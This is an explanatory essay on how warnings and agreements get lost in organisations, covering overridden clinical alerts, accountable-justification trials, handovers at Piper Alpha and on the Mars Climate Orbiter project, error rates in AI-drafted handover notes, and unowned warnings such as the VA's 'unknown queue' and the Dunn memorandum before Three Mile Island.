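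The argument against poor alerts is that they cause *alert fatigue*, in which people who see too many irrelevant warnings stop reading them and override the important ones too. The Alabama figures fit this explanation, since prescribers overrode alerts about potentially life-threatening reactions almost as often (98.5%) as other alerts (98.9%). They also fit a hospital where most patients had already taken the drug safely. Harm is a better test, but only five of the 23 studies that Poly and colleagues reviewed looked at it. All five linked inappropriate overrides to more adverse drug events. An override rate alone therefore can't prove carelessness or harm, and finding out which overrides were mistakes requires looking at the patients.

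### Overrides of AI predictions

Fixed rules trigger most medication alerts. Studies of machine-learning predictions are newer, and two of them show that disagreement with a prediction can have very different outcomes.

In *Clinical Trial Notifications Triggered by Artificial Intelligence–Detected Cancer Progression* (2025), researchers emailed doctors when an AI model detected that a patient's cancer was progressing and the patient might soon need a new treatment, and asked in a short survey whether they agreed. The researchers sent 2,136 emails and received 254 responses, of which 44 disagreed with the prediction. They reviewed those 44 cases by hand and found only one clear false positive. In 27, the scans were ambiguous or the disease was progressing slowly, and in five they could find no obvious explanation. Someone who had only the survey answers could have mistaken all 44 for errors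 by the model. A bigger problem is that nobody knows what the doctors thought about the 88% of emails that went unanswered.

In *Deep Learning–Assisted Diagnosis of Middle Ear Diseases in Otoendoscopy* (2026), clinicians were usually wrong when they rejected the AI's advice. They diagnosed ear conditions from images, saw the AI's recommendation and could then change their diagnosis. Their first diagnosis differed from the AI's in 499 assessments. They accepted the AI's answer in 395 of these and were right 95.9% of the time. They rejected it in the other 104 and were right 31.7% of the time. Professors were right in 11 of their 26 rejections and junior residents in 8 of their 48.

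The researchers could check every answer against a known diagnosis because the exercise used stored images. Staff on a ward seldom know the diagnosis when a doctor overrides a prediction, and may never learn it unless someone goes back to the case. The two studies also don't support a general assumption about whether the doctor or the software is right, since overrides may be mostly sound when the warning comes from a crude duplicate-drug rule and mostly mistaken when it comes from an accurate image classifier.

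### Do compulsory reasons improve decisions?

Alsaidan and colleagues recommended removing the "no reason selected" option. That would fill the blanks, but doctors who now choose that option might pick another one instead. Better evidence comes from trials of *accountable justification*, in which clinicians type a reason that their colleagues can see in the patient's record. In most versions, if they leave the box empty, the software adds a line stating that they gave no justification. The idea is that people will reconsider an unusual decision if they have to explain it to their peers.

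Meeker, Linder and colleagues (2016) reported the most encouraging result in *Effect of Behavioral Interventions on Inappropriate Antibiotic Prescribing Among Primary Care Practices*. Among clinicians who had to justify antibiotics for respiratory infections, the prescribing rate fell from 23.2% to 5.2%, according to MDedge's *Behavioral interventions cut inappropriate antibiotic prescribing*. The control group's rate also fell, from 24.1% to 13.1%, so requiring justifications accounts for roughly 7 points of the 18-point drop.

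Two other trials found no clear effect. *Behavioral interventions to reduce inappropriate antibiotic prescribing* (Persell, Doctor and colleagues, 2016) tested the same idea with 28 clinicians at one clinic. Prescribing fell steeply whether or not clinicians had to justify it, perhaps because they all knew researchers were watching. The trial was too small to rule out a large effect in either direction.

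Kraemer, Althouse and colleagues (2022), in *Effect of Different Interventions to Help Primary Care Clinicians*, studied opioid prescriptions for 22,616 patients with acute pain. The adjusted odds of a prescription were 26% lower where clinicians had to type a reason, but the uncertainty range was wide, from a 54% reduction to an 18% increase. The health systems had also asked the researchers not to add a statement when a clinician left the box empty, which removed some of the social pressure. The odds were 40% lower in practices where clinicians received monthly emails comparing them with their peers, but they were already 40% lower there before the first email, so something else about those practices may explain the difference.

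A larger trial had more positive results. Persell, Petito and colleagues (2024), in *Reducing Care Overuse in Older Patients Using Professional Norms and Accountability*, randomised 60 practices, half of which had clinicians receive alerts when they ordered tests or treatment that older patients probably did not need. One alert warned that, without a justification, "the unnecessary test will be noted on the health record" (HealthDay, *Doctor 'Alert' Warnings Helped One Health System Reduce Unnecessary Tests*). Over 18 months, prostate cancer screening fell by 8.7 tests a year per 100 patients compared with practices that received only education, and urine testing fell by 5.5.

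The alerts combined this threat with information about harms and professional norms, so the trial can't show how much the justification contributed. Some of the fall may also reflect changes in documentation, because the researchers could not always tell an unnecessary test from a necessary one whose reason nobody had documented. A doctor who learns to record a symptom before ordering a test will appear to order fewer unnecessary tests. The alerts may also have caused some harm. Overtreatment of diabetes fell slightly, but poorly controlled diabetes became slightly more common among patients who had previously been overtreated.

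The explanations are often poor evidence of good judgement. Those in the Chicago pilots averaged 28.7 characters, and some were a single word, such as "discussed". In 65% of cases, the three physicians who rated them could not tell whether the decision was appropriate, although they saw only the typed text, not the rest of the notes. Clinicians typed an explanation for only 21% of the alerts about unnecessary tests, but they may have responded to some of the others by cancelling the order, which needed no explanation.

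Forcing doctors to respond can also cause new mistakes. The kidney alert would not close until the doctor accepted it, deferred it or gave a reason for overriding it. Samal and colleagues found four cases in which a doctor had apparently ordered a drug by mistake through the alert, and patients pointed out the error. Doctors could also avoid giving a reason by choosing "remind me next visit", which they did 182 times.

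The four trials suggest that asking doctors for a visible, typed justification can discourage decisions they could easily forgo, such as prescribing an antibiotic for a cold. They give little reason to think that a compulsory menu would do the same when no colleague sees the answer, and such a menu may mainly add a click. None of the trials tested whether storing a reason led anyone to carry out the monitoring they had promised.

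The benefits may also depend on keeping the alerts on. ECRI's *Stopping Behavioral Interventions May Cause Rebound in Inappropriate Antibiotic Prescribing* (2017) reports that inappropriate prescribing rose again after Meeker and colleagues' interventions ended. HealthDay's *Effect of Behavioral Intervention on Reducing Care Overuse in Seniors Not Sustained* (2025) reports that, in the later trial, the reduction in urine tests lasted after the alerts stopped, but the reduction in prostate screening did not.

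## What is lost when an agreement is only spoken?

A spoken agreement may leave no record except the memories of the people in the room, which may differ, whereas prescribing software at least logs that someone overrode a warning. Two colleagues can agree that a machine is "off for maintenance" without noticing that one means it is in pieces and the other means it could be running again in ten minutes, because the phrase fits both.

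A condition can also be lost when someone passes on a "yes". In the invented sepsis example, the manager would have told anyone who asked that the clinical lead had approved the new threshold, which was accurate but left out the weekly check. Bhabra and colleagues measured this kind of loss in 2007, in *An Experimental Comparison of Handover Methods*, by passing information about 12 simulated patients through five handovers in a row. When doctors only spoke, 2.5% of the information survived, compared with 85.5% when they also took notes and 99% when they used a printed sheet. Real losses are probably smaller, because nobody in the experiment could examine the patients or look anything up, and a single condition is easier to remember than a dozen case histories.

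Finally, the next shift may never hear of the agreement. AHRQ PSNet's *Tacit Handover, Overt Mishap* describes a patient who was due to have a drain removed from the spinal canal under general anaesthesia. The on-call anaesthetist did not know that general anaesthesia was planned and tried to pull the drain out while the patient was awake. The drain broke, and a surgeon had to operate to retrieve the piece left inside. The patient suffered no major consequences.

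### Piper Alpha

The best-known industrial case of a failed handover happened on Piper Alpha, an oil platform in the North Sea. Explosions and fires destroyed the platform on 6 July 1988 and killed 167 people, including two rescuers. Lord Cullen, a Scottish judge, led the public inquiry, and the Center for Chemical Process Safety's *Piper Alpha Case History* (2005) condenses his report.

The platform had two pumps, A and B, for injecting condensate into the main oil pipeline. Condensate is a light, highly flammable liquid made up of propane and similar hydrocarbons. On 6 July, pump B was running and pump A was out of service for maintenance, so workers removed pump A's pressure safety valve for testing. They covered the open pipe with a blank flange, a metal disc that closes off the end. The valve had been one level above the pump, so someone standing at the pump could not easily see that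 it was missing.

Each job had its own *permit to work*, a form that authorises a particular piece of maintenance and that staff must sign off before the equipment goes back into use. Neither permit mentioned the other. Sylvester-Evans (1990), whose firm investigated the disaster for the Crown, describes the normal filing system in *"Background" to the Piper Alpha Tragedy*. The control room kept permits in pigeonholes sorted by location, so the permits for the valve and the pump, which were on different levels, belonged in different slots. Suspended permits normally went to the Safety Office, where staff filed them under the contractor's name. Someone looking for the papers on pump A would have had little chance of finding the permit for its valve.

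The valve was ready to refit by the end of the day shift, but there was not enough time left, so the workers decided to finish the next day rather than stay late. Their supervisor suspended the permit and returned it to the control room without telling the operations staff the status of the work. At the shift handover, staff discussed the work on the pump but not the valve, which nobody had entered in the control room log or the maintenance log.

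Pump B stopped 10 to 15 minutes before the explosion, and the operators could not restart it. They needed one of the pumps to continue production. A production supervisor collected the permit for pump A and signed it off so that the pump could return to service, and the maintenance supervisor signed it too. Because of how the platform organised its permits, the operators could have learned of the missing valve only by going to look (Lloyd's Market Association, 2025). They apparently started pump A, and condensate leaked from the blank flange and caught fire at about 22:00.

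The handover was accurate but incomplete, which may have made it more dangerous than no handover at all, because the night shift had an explanation for why pump A was off and so had less reason to look for another. The explanation may also have meant different things to different people. The inquiry spent much time on whether the pump had been shut down for its two-yearly maintenance or for repairs to a vibrating coupling, because some staff would have isolated it differently for the two jobs.

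Unlike the workers at Boeing who never created a removal record for the door plug, the maintenance staff on Piper Alpha filled in a form for the valve, but they did not have the conversation that was supposed to go with it. The procedure required supervisors to return a permit in person to the responsible operations representative, who could then have asked what state the job was in, but supervisors often left permits on the control room desk at the end of a shift. Operations staff often did not inspect a job before suspending its permit, and signatures and gas test results were frequently missing.

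Occidental, which operated the platform, had good reason to know about these habits. A worker had died in 1987, partly because of a failure in the permit system, and the company had pleaded guilty in court. A senior maintenance technician had also raised concerns about the system at a meeting at company headquarters earlier in 1988. Neither led to substantial improvement. The safety operator who monitored the permits reported no problems, and managers took that to mean there were none. When the government published the inquiry's report, the energy secretary told the House of Commons that Cullen had identified the underlying causes as failures of communication and weaknesses in management control (Hansard, 1990).

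### What the inquiry had to infer

Some of this account is inference, partly because the authorities judged it impractical to recover the equipment from the seabed. According to The Chemical Engineer's *Piper Alpha*, everyone who saw the gas cloud directly also died, as did all the senior managers on the platform.

The inquiry had direct evidence that pump B had stopped and that two supervisors had signed off the permit for pump A. It also had a copy of what appeared to be the valve's permit, which searchers recovered from the accommodation block. It had to infer that the operators then started pump A, that the flange was loose, and that the night shift did not know about the valve. It could also say only where the valve's permit probably was that evening, based on what staff normally did.

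Other explanations remained possible for a long time. When Sylvester-Evans wrote, shortly before Cullen reported, the Crown's lawyers had ruled out many rival theories but still allowed a theoretical possibility that condensate vapour had ignited inside the pipe and dislodged a properly fitted flange. Another theory was that ice-like deposits had blocked pump B's pipework and caused its safety valve to fail. The lawyers considered this technically feasible, but the survivors' evidence pointed against it. Cullen concluded that the most likely cause was a leak through an unsecured flange at the site of pump A's missing valve. As little as 30 kg of condensate, escaping over about thirty seconds, would have been enough. A civil court later found that a contractor's employee had failed to fit the flange securely and blamed the combined negligence of the contractor and the operator, according to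 CMS's *Caledonia North Sea Limited against British Telecommunications Plc and linked appeals*.

Whether the flange was loose or tight, the pump should have stayed off while its safety valve was missing, and the people deciding whether to start it needed to learn that at handover. If pump B had caused the explosion, however, the failure to mention the missing valve would have been a serious lapse that happened to do no harm.

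### Mars Climate Orbiter

A concern can stay informal even when people put it in writing. NASA lost its Mars Climate Orbiter on 23 September 1999, when it reached Mars about 170 km lower than planned. The direct cause was a unit error. Ground software gave the force of thruster firings in pound-seconds, but the navigation software treated the figures as newton-seconds, which understated the effect of each firing by a factor of 4.45. A written specification already required metric units, which the software did not follow, so a better record of what the teams had agreed would not have prevented the error. But the navigators had seen signs of trouble for five months, and NASA's *Mars Climate Orbiter Mishap Investigation Board Phase I Report* (1999) describes how they handled their concerns.

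The navigators began using the thruster files in April 1999 and within a week saw that something in them was wrong. They worried about discrepancies in the calculated path through the spring and summer. As the spacecraft neared Mars, they calculated its path in three ways. The method that relied only on the Doppler shift of its radio signal consistently put it closer to the planet than the others did, and nobody resolved the difference.

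The Mars Climate Orbiter project had a formal procedure for reporting problems, called an Incident, Surprise, Anomaly report. Navigators who were worried about the spacecraft's trajectory used e-mail instead, and some people on the project did not understand what the formal report was for. An e-mail thread can lapse without a decision, whereas an entry in a problem-tracking system is meant to stay open until someone closes it. According to NASA's *The Mars Climate Orbiter Mishap* (2009), the navigators discussed the trajectory among themselves but did not fully convey their worries to the spacecraft's operators or the project's managers.

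The navigators had planned for the spacecraft to pass 226 km above Mars at its closest point. In the last week they lowered their estimate to between 150 and 170 km, and about an hour before the engine was due to fire, to as little as 110 km. The spacecraft could survive down to about 80 km. Shortly before the engine sequence began, the team discussed a request for an extra manoeuvre that could have raised the path, but did not carry it out. The tests and procedures for it were unfinished, and there was no longer time for it in the onboard schedule. Later calculations put the actual closest point at 57 km.

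On 27 September, four days after the loss, the navigators consulted the spacecraft engineers about the discrepancies. The unit error was found two days later. The same conversation in May might have had the same result, although losing the spacecraft had given everyone a stronger reason to look. A formal report could have prompted that conversation, and the investigation board concluded that failing to use the tracking system properly helped the problem slip "through the cracks". The board also explained that the error was hard to see because the thrusters pushed the spacecraft mostly at right angles to the line of sight from Earth, and Doppler measurements could not detect that push directly. A report filed in May would have described an unexplained discrepancy, and a busy project might have given it a low priority.

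For the sister mission, which was due to land on Mars that December, the board recommended more face-to-face contact between the teams, including a daily meeting of perhaps 15 minutes to tell everyone what was happening. It also told the project to encourage staff to write up any issue as a formal report, and to keep whoever raised it informed until someone formally closed it.

### Structured handover in hospitals

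An accident can show how a handover failed, but not how much harm better handovers would prevent. Hospitals have better evidence on this because their shifts change every day and researchers can count errors across thousands of patients.

The most influential study is of I-PASS, a method for handing over patients. The letters stand for illness severity, patient summary, action list, situation awareness and contingency plans, and synthesis by the receiver, in which the incoming doctor restates the main points and asks questions. *Changes in Medical Errors after Implementation of a Handoff Program* (Starmer et al., 2014) reported results from nine paediatric training programmes in North America. Junior doctors received training in the method, a standard written document to go with the conversation, and feedback from senior doctors who watched them use it.

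The researchers compared 10,740 admissions from before and after the change:

| Per 100 admissions | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Medical errors | 24.5 | 18.8 |
| Preventable harm to patients | 4.7 | 3.3 |
| Harm that nobody could have prevented | 3.0 | 2.8 |

Errors fell by 23% and preventable harm by 30%. The small change in unpreventable harm could have been due to chance. Spoken handovers still took about two and a half minutes per patient.

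The study compared hospitals before and after the programmes, with no comparison group that carried on as usual, so the hospitals may have been improving anyway. Doctors may also have been more careful because they knew that researchers were watching. These explanations are less likely because the sites started at different times, so a single outside event could not easily account for the whole improvement. Unpreventable harm also stayed about the same, as one would expect if the method had improved communication and the patients had not simply become healthier. But errors fell significantly at only six of the nine sites, and the study cannot separate the effect of the written document from that of the training or the feedback.

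Later studies suggest that I-PASS improves communication, but it is less clear whether it reduces harm. *Implementation of the I-PASS Handoff Program in Diverse Clinical Environments* (Starmer et al., 2023) covers 32 hospitals that adopted I-PASS with help from outside mentors. Harmful events related to handovers fell by 47%, but clinicians reported these events themselves and, having just learned a new method, may have wanted to believe that it worked. *Effect of Standardized Handoff Curriculum on Improved Clinician Preparedness in the Intensive Care Unit* (Parent et al., 2018) describes a stronger test, which randomised the order in which eight intensive care units adopted a version of I-PASS. Clinicians were much less likely to say that a poor handover had left them unprepared, but the researchers found no change in how long patients stayed in intensive care or spent on a ventilator. Those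 outcomes depend on many things besides handover, so the trial may have missed a real benefit.

Together, these studies make it likely that structured handovers reduce errors. The amount of harm they prevent is less certain, and the 30% figure should not be applied to other workplaces.

### Reading an order back

Spoken medical orders are riskier than written ones because the listener may mishear a drug or a dose. A common safeguard is *read-back*, in which a nurse who takes an order by telephone writes it down and reads it aloud to the doctor, who confirms or corrects it.

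*Improving Patient Safety by Repeating (Read-Back) Telephone Reports of Critical Information* (Barenfanger et al., 2004) tested a similar practice in laboratories that telephoned urgent test results to clinicians. Callers asked the recipient to repeat the message and found errors in 29 of 822 calls (3.5%). That proportion is small, but hospital laboratories make many calls, and repeating a message takes only seconds. The study covered test results, and the rate for spoken drug orders could be higher or lower.

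Read-back compares what one person said with what the other heard. If a nurse hears "fifty" when the doctor said "fifteen", repeating the number gives the doctor a chance to notice. If the doctor is thinking of the wrong patient and says "fifty" by mistake, the nurse will repeat it correctly and the doctor will probably confirm it. A condition that nobody mentioned will also be missing from the repetition. Repeating an instruction does not ensure that anyone follows it, as the South African airliner collision of 1962 showed.

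Restating an order in different words can catch more errors than repeating it. If a nurse says, "So I give fifty because her pain is worse," the doctor can correct the nurse's understanding of the reason even if they both have the number right. The synthesis step in I-PASS works similarly. Neither technique helps the person who comes on duty eight hours later unless someone writes down what the doctor and nurse agreed.

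### Handover notes written by AI

Hospitals have begun to test whether AI can do some of this writing. *Developing and Evaluating Large Language Model–Generated Emergency Medicine Handoff Notes* (Hartman et al., 2024) used the records of 1,600 patients at a New York hospital to test a language model that drafted notes for patients moving from the emergency department to a ward. The model's notes scored higher than the doctors' own on automated measures, which compare a summary's content with other text. But three emergency physicians who read a sample of 50 preferred the doctors' notes, rating them 4.50 out of 5 for patient safety and the model's 4.06, although they judged none of the model's notes a critical risk. A note can therefore contain more detail and still be slightly less safe, perhaps because it does not highlight what the next doctor most needs to know.

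*A Framework to Assess Clinical Safety and Hallucination Rates of LLMs for Medical Text Summarisation* (Asgari et al., 2025) measured omissions directly in notes that models wrote from transcripts of medical consultations, a task similar to writing a handover note. Clinicians found invented or unsupported content in 1.47% of the sentences in the notes. The notes left out relevant content from 3.45% of the sentences in the transcripts, and the clinicians classed about one in six of these omissions as major. The two percentages have different bases and can't be compared directly, but the counts can. There were 1,712 omissions and 191 inventions, though a larger share of the inventions (44%) was major. Newer models may do better on both.

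Omissions are also harder to correct. If a note lists a drug the doctor doesn't recognize, she can check it, but if a condition is missing, she sees nothing to question. A doctor who was in the conversation may notice the gap if she reviews the draft straight away, but the one who takes over at night has only the finished note.

A model that summarises a patient's chart cannot include an agreement that two doctors reached in the corridor and never recorded. On Piper Alpha, the valve appeared in neither log, so even a perfect summary of both would have left it out. A tool that records and transcribes conversations could capture the doctors' agreement, but only if it was switched on at the time and its summary kept any condition they had attached.

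### Keeping the conversation

People who work under time pressure may object that this undervalues speech. A telephone call takes a minute, while a form may take ten and then wait in a queue. Speech also conveys doubt better. The clinical lead in the sepsis example could have shown her unease by hesitating, and the manager could have asked how many patients worried her. A form with boxes for "approved" and "rejected" would have allowed neither. The evidence largely supports this objection. Safety Solutions' *Handover tools and techniques for high-risk industries* reports that a review of handover research in these industries found that speech gives workers easier access to key information than documents do. Twelve of the review's 14 papers on energy production also described reading the logs as a top priority at handover.

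*Shift handover*, guidance from the UK's national regulator, the Health and Safety Executive, recommends that handovers take place face to face, with both sides sharing responsibility, and that they use both spoken and written communication. It also advises organisations to plan maintenance so that it finishes within one shift where possible, which would have spared the night crew on Piper Alpha from inheriting a half-finished job.

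The practical remedy is therefore to continue making agreements in conversation but write down the outcome. A sentence or two is usually enough to record the decision, any condition attached to it, and who will do what by when. The note should also include any remaining doubt, in the words of the person who has it. Whoever didn't write the note should then read and correct it while both people still remember the discussion, because that is when misunderstandings are easiest to catch. A full transcript is unnecessary, and people might speak less freely if they expected one.

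The note also has to be where the next person will look. The valve on Piper Alpha had a written permit, but the two supervisors who signed off pump A had a different one. If someone had written on the pump permit that the safety valve was out, the supervisors would have seen it even though nobody mentioned it at the handover.

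## What happens when no one is named to act on a warning?

A written warning can reach the right inbox and still lead to no action if whoever reads it thinks someone else is responsible for the next step. The best evidence on this comes from hospitals, where computers log who received and who opened each abnormal test result, and the patient's chart usually shows whether anyone acted on it.

In *Timely Follow-Up of Abnormal Diagnostic Imaging Test Results in an Outpatient Setting* (2009), Singh, Thomas and colleagues tracked X-rays and other scans of outpatients at a veterans' hospital in Houston, Texas, and its five satellite clinics. When a radiologist marked a scan as needing action, the software sent an alert to the clinician who had ordered it. Between November 2007 and June 2008, 1,196 of 123,638 scans (just under 1%) produced an alert.

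Nobody opened 217 of these alerts (18.1%) within two weeks. After four weeks, the researchers read the patients' charts and phoned the clinicians if a chart showed no response. In 92 cases (7.7%), nobody had followed up the result. Clinicians missed the follow-up for 7.3% of opened alerts and 9.7% of unopened ones, a difference that chance could explain. So in roughly 71 of the 92 cases, someone had opened the alert but nobody had followed up.

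About two-thirds of the 92 scans had raised suspicion of a new cancer. Within nine months, 26 of them had led to a new diagnosis, which was cancer in 11 cases. In half of the 92 cases, the clinician took the appropriate step within a week of the researchers' phone call. Many clinicians may therefore have needed only a prompt addressed to them personally.

### The second alert

When a trainee, a specialist or a stand-in ordered a scan, the hospital had the software also alert the patient's regular primary care clinician as a safeguard. The odds that nobody opened the alert, and the odds that nobody followed up in time, were both about twice as high when the alert went to two people instead of one, even though the researchers counted follow-up by either person.

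Singh and colleagues suggest that each clinician may have assumed the other was dealing with the alert. Seven of the clinicians they phoned said, without being asked, that follow-up was someone else's job. The evidence is not conclusive. Alerts went to two clinicians only when someone other than the patient's regular clinician had ordered the scan, and such patients may be easier to lose track of anyway. The estimate for missed follow-up is also imprecise, and the true increase in the odds could be as small as 6%.

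The Department of Veterans Affairs (VA), which runs these hospitals, has since tried to fix the wider problem of missed results, with little success. *Medical Home Implementation and Follow-Up of Cancer-Related Abnormal Test Results* (Rajan, Sarvepalli and colleagues, 2024) uses records from 2006 to 2019 to study the VA's move to team-based primary care between 2010 and 2012, which cost about $2 billion. Missed follow-up fell for most of the cancer-related tests studied, but only briefly. Averaged across clinics and years, the share of abnormal results with no sign of timely follow-up ranged from about 25% for a liver cancer marker to 56% for blood tests that can point to bowel cancer. These figures come from a computer search, and earlier checks found that 18% to 44% of the cases such searches flag are false alarms, so the figures can't be compared directly with the 7.7% in Houston.

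*A Virtual Breakthrough Series Collaborative for Missed Test Results* (Zubkoff, Zimolzak and colleagues, 2024) reports a randomised trial of a coaching programme at 11 VA medical centres. The follow-up rate changed by less than one percentage point for both suspected bowel and suspected lung cancer, although the trial could not rule out a change of about five points in either direction. The trial provides little evidence on whether making someone responsible for follow-up helps, because each centre chose its own improvements. Ten of the 11 gave patients easier access to their results, while only two revised their policies, for example to make sure that a backup clinician followed up.

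Responsibility can also be unclear outside the VA. *Communicating blood test results in primary care*, a 2025 review, found that clinicians, other staff and patients disagreed about who should follow up a result. In *Untimely follow-up after cervical cancer screening*, Belgian clinicians described a process with several handovers and no standard pathway, in which one part of a result often arrives before the rest.

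### When does adding a recipient make things worse?

*Diffusion of responsibility* is the tendency of people to do less when they know others could act instead. It can cancel the benefit of sending a warning to a second person, as a calculation with invented figures shows.

Suppose a clinician acts on 90% of warnings when no one else receives them, so 10% go unhandled. The hospital then sends each warning to two clinicians, and each acts on only 60% because each expects the other to act. If their decisions are independent, 0.4 × 0.4 = 16% of warnings go unhandled.

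More generally, let *p* be the chance that a sole recipient acts, and *r* the chance that each of *n* recipients acts when they know about one another. If they act independently, the share of warnings that nobody handles is (1 − *r*)^*n*. More warnings go unhandled than with a sole recipient when this exceeds 1 − *p*, which happens when *r* is below 1 − (1 − *p*)^(1/*n*). The table gives this break-even value of *r* for a few cases.

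| A sole recipient acts | Each of two must act at least | Each of three must act at least |
|---|---|---|
| 50% of the time | 29% | 21% |
| 90% of the time | 68% | 54% |
| 99% of the time | 90% | 78% |

A second recipient is therefore most likely to help when the first is unreliable. If the first almost always acts, even a modest loss of attention can outweigh the benefit of adding a second. Someone who acts on 99% of warnings misses one in a hundred, while two people who each independently act on 85% together miss more than two in a hundred.

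Real recipients seldom act independently. Both may be busy in the same week, or both may ignore alerts that look dull. In the 60% example, if they always neglect the same warnings, 40% go unhandled. If they talk to each other and one picks up whatever the other leaves, the figure could fall to zero. Whether or not they act independently, adding a second recipient does harm when the chance that both neglect a warning is higher than the chance that a sole recipient would.

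### The unknown queue

An order for care can also go where no one receives it. In October 2020, the VA hospital in Spokane, Washington, became the first to use a new electronic record system from Cerner, which Oracle bought in 2022. To order a scan or a follow-up appointment, a doctor had to choose a location from a drop-down menu, which included locations that didn't work for that type of order. If the doctor picked one of these, the software showed the order as successful but put it in a list called the *unknown queue*. The clinic that was supposed to provide the care never received the order.

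The VA's new health record software had sent more than 11,000 orders to an "unknown queue" by June 2021, according to the VA Office of Inspector General's *New Electronic Health Record’s Unknown Queue Caused Multiple Events of Patient Harm* (2022). About 77% were for radiology, and the rest included appointments, heart tests and referrals. One VA leader compared the system to a post office that hides undeliverable letters behind a bush instead of returning them to the sender.

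Patients were the first to notice, and some asked why nobody had scheduled their scans. Four days after the launch, a radiology technician reported lost orders to Cerner, whose support staff found more than 2,000 the next day. Hospital staff could not produce a list of the queue themselves until March 2022. Until then, a Cerner employee sent them one each day, and they had to cancel and re-enter every order on it.

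VA clinicians reviewed 1,286 of the orders and identified 149 cases of harm, of which they classed 2 as major, 52 as moderate and 95 as minor. The Inspector General did not check these figures independently. In one of the major cases, a psychiatrist had ordered a follow-up appointment in four weeks for a homeless veteran who had recently screened positive for suicide risk. The order went into the queue, but nobody booked the appointment. Six weeks after the first visit, the veteran phoned a crisis line from a park with a plan to use a razor, and was admitted to a psychiatric unit.

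The VA's deputy secretary wrote that orders mostly go unfulfilled because of human error, such as mistakes in data entry. The Inspector General replied that the software let doctors sign invalid orders and then indicated that the orders had gone through. The deputy secretary also objected to counting the radiology orders, which some radiology staff could find in another part of the system. Excluding those orders would still leave a total of 2,512.

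It was also unclear who should have known about the queue. Cerner supplied a document stating that a VA leader had approved use of the queue in January 2020, but that leader and the leader's supervisor told inspectors they had not heard of the queue before the launch. Even if the approval was genuine, it had not led anyone at the hospital to watch the queue.

The queue continued to fill after everyone knew about it. In September 2021 Cerner removed the mismatched locations from the menu, and in February 2022 it added a warning for doctors. In June 2022, the official in charge of the new system told the inspectors that the work was complete and that the queue held 28 orders on average. The inspectors had found 522 that morning across six medical centres.

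### The Dunn memorandum

In the VA's case, no one saw the orders. Before the accident at Three Mile Island, several managers read a clear warning, but no one issued an instruction in response.

On 28 March 1979, a relief valve stuck open at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania and let cooling water escape from the reactor. Emergency pumps began to replace the water. The operators misread an instrument and thought the system was too full, so they cut back the pumps, and part of the core melted.

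Operators at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio had made much the same mistake in September 1977, but that reactor was running at low power and was not damaged. Babcock & Wilcox had supplied the reactors at both plants. Bert Dunn, the manager responsible for its analysis of emergency cooling, wrote to the company's licensing manager, James Taylor, on 9 February 1978, with copies to other colleagues. Dunn warned that the same mistake at full power could have uncovered the core and damaged the fuel. He asked for new operating procedures that let operators stop the pumps only when specified readings showed it was safe. He revised the criteria a week later, after discussing them with a colleague.

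The department that dealt with customers did not send the instruction. Its staff worried that leaving the pumps on could fill the system completely and force water out through the relief valves. In August 1978, one of its managers, Donald Hallman, raised these concerns in a memo to Bruce Karrasch, who managed the department responsible for how the plant's systems worked together. Hallman wrote that the plants had not yet heard about the change, and acknowledged that the existing policy might leave the core uncovered. Karrasch treated the matter as routine. Thirteen months after Dunn's first memo, the operators at Three Mile Island still had no new instruction.

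The President's Commission on the Accident at Three Mile Island, chaired by the mathematician John Kemeny, reconstructed this correspondence in 1979. It attributed the accident to a series of human, institutional and mechanical failures, including equipment faults and deficient training, rather than to the missing instruction alone. Even if an instruction had arrived, the operators might not have read it, or might have misapplied it under stress. But the Commission concluded that the operators' errors had turned what should have been a minor incident into a serious accident, and cutting back the pumps was the error Dunn had wanted to prevent.

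Nobody at Babcock & Wilcox rejected Dunn's advice, and Hallman's technical question was reasonable. But Karrasch's department had no deadline for answering it, and nobody had decided what the plants should do in the meantime, so the plants kept using the procedures Dunn considered dangerous.

### Four faults in ownership

A concern may have no owner, two owners, an owner without authority or an owner who has left. These faults are worth distinguishing because fixing one can make another worse. For example, adding a second recipient protects against an absent owner but may make a reliable owner less likely to act.

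The unknown queue is the clearest case of *no owner*. Doctors believed they had passed on their orders, and nobody at the hospital was responsible for looking for stray ones. The harm can't be blamed on carelessness by the clinics, because they did not know the orders existed.

The double alerts in Houston are the best evidence on warnings with *two owners*, although they show an association, not a proven cause. The weekly check in the invented sepsis example had a similar weakness.

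*An owner without authority* receives the concern but can't do what it requires. This happened at the same Houston hospital with a screening test for hidden blood in stool, a possible sign of bowel cancer. *Improving follow-up of abnormal cancer screens using electronic health records* (Singh, Wilson and colleagues, 2009) found that when a sample arrived, laboratory staff often could not tell which clinician had requested the test. They entered a laboratory colleague as the person ordering it and expected the software to copy any positive result to the patient's primary care clinician. Because of a wrong setting, the software alerted only a laboratory employee for about a third of positive results, and that employee did not know that the clinician had not been alerted.

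Clinicians missed timely follow-up for 29.9% of these results, compared with 4.5% of the others. After the hospital corrected the setting in November 2008, the figure fell immediately to 5.4% and stayed low for the four months the researchers tracked it. The study was not randomised, but the correction is the likely cause because the fall was immediate and the other results showed no matching fall. No patient in the study had a delayed cancer diagnosis. A second recipient helped in this case because the first could not refer patients for a colonoscopy.

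The Dunn memorandum is a less clear example of the same fault. Dunn understood the danger but could not instruct the plants himself, and Hallman's department, which could, did not feel able to settle the technical question. A concern can stall this way even when everyone who handles it is competent and takes it seriously. Staff at an AI company may be in a similar position if they can flag a dangerous user but others decide whether to call the police, as at OpenAI before the shooting at Tumbler Ridge, Canada.

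The person responsible for a warning may simply have gone off shift. *Dampening and Amplifying Clinical Uncertainty*, a 2026 study of a children's cancer service, reports that the doctor who ordered a test is often not on duty when the result arrives days or weeks later. *Variation in the Management of Test Results after Hospital Discharge*, a 2026 survey of doctors who treat children in hospital, found that only 12% of hospital specialists and 8% of trainees thought it was always or often clear who should follow up results that arrived after a patient had gone home. Among the specialists, 72% relied on reminders they had to manage themselves.

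A warning can still be acted on when its owner is absent. In the Houston imaging study, nobody opened 49% of the alerts for scans that trainees had ordered, compared with 14% for senior physicians. Trainees worked in the clinic for a day or less every two weeks, yet their patients were not significantly more likely to miss follow-up. Charts showed a response to 74 of the unopened alerts, and 40 of those responses came from another clinician. Informal cover seems to have worked well there, though it depended on a colleague happening to notice the result.

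### Is a single owner a single point of failure?

A named person can fall ill, go on leave or forget. If everyone else has learned to leave warnings to that person, one absence could be worse than the confusion of having no one named. This is a sound objection to naming an owner and doing nothing more. It is weaker if the owner has a deputy and a deadline, and if something safe happens by default when neither person acts in time.

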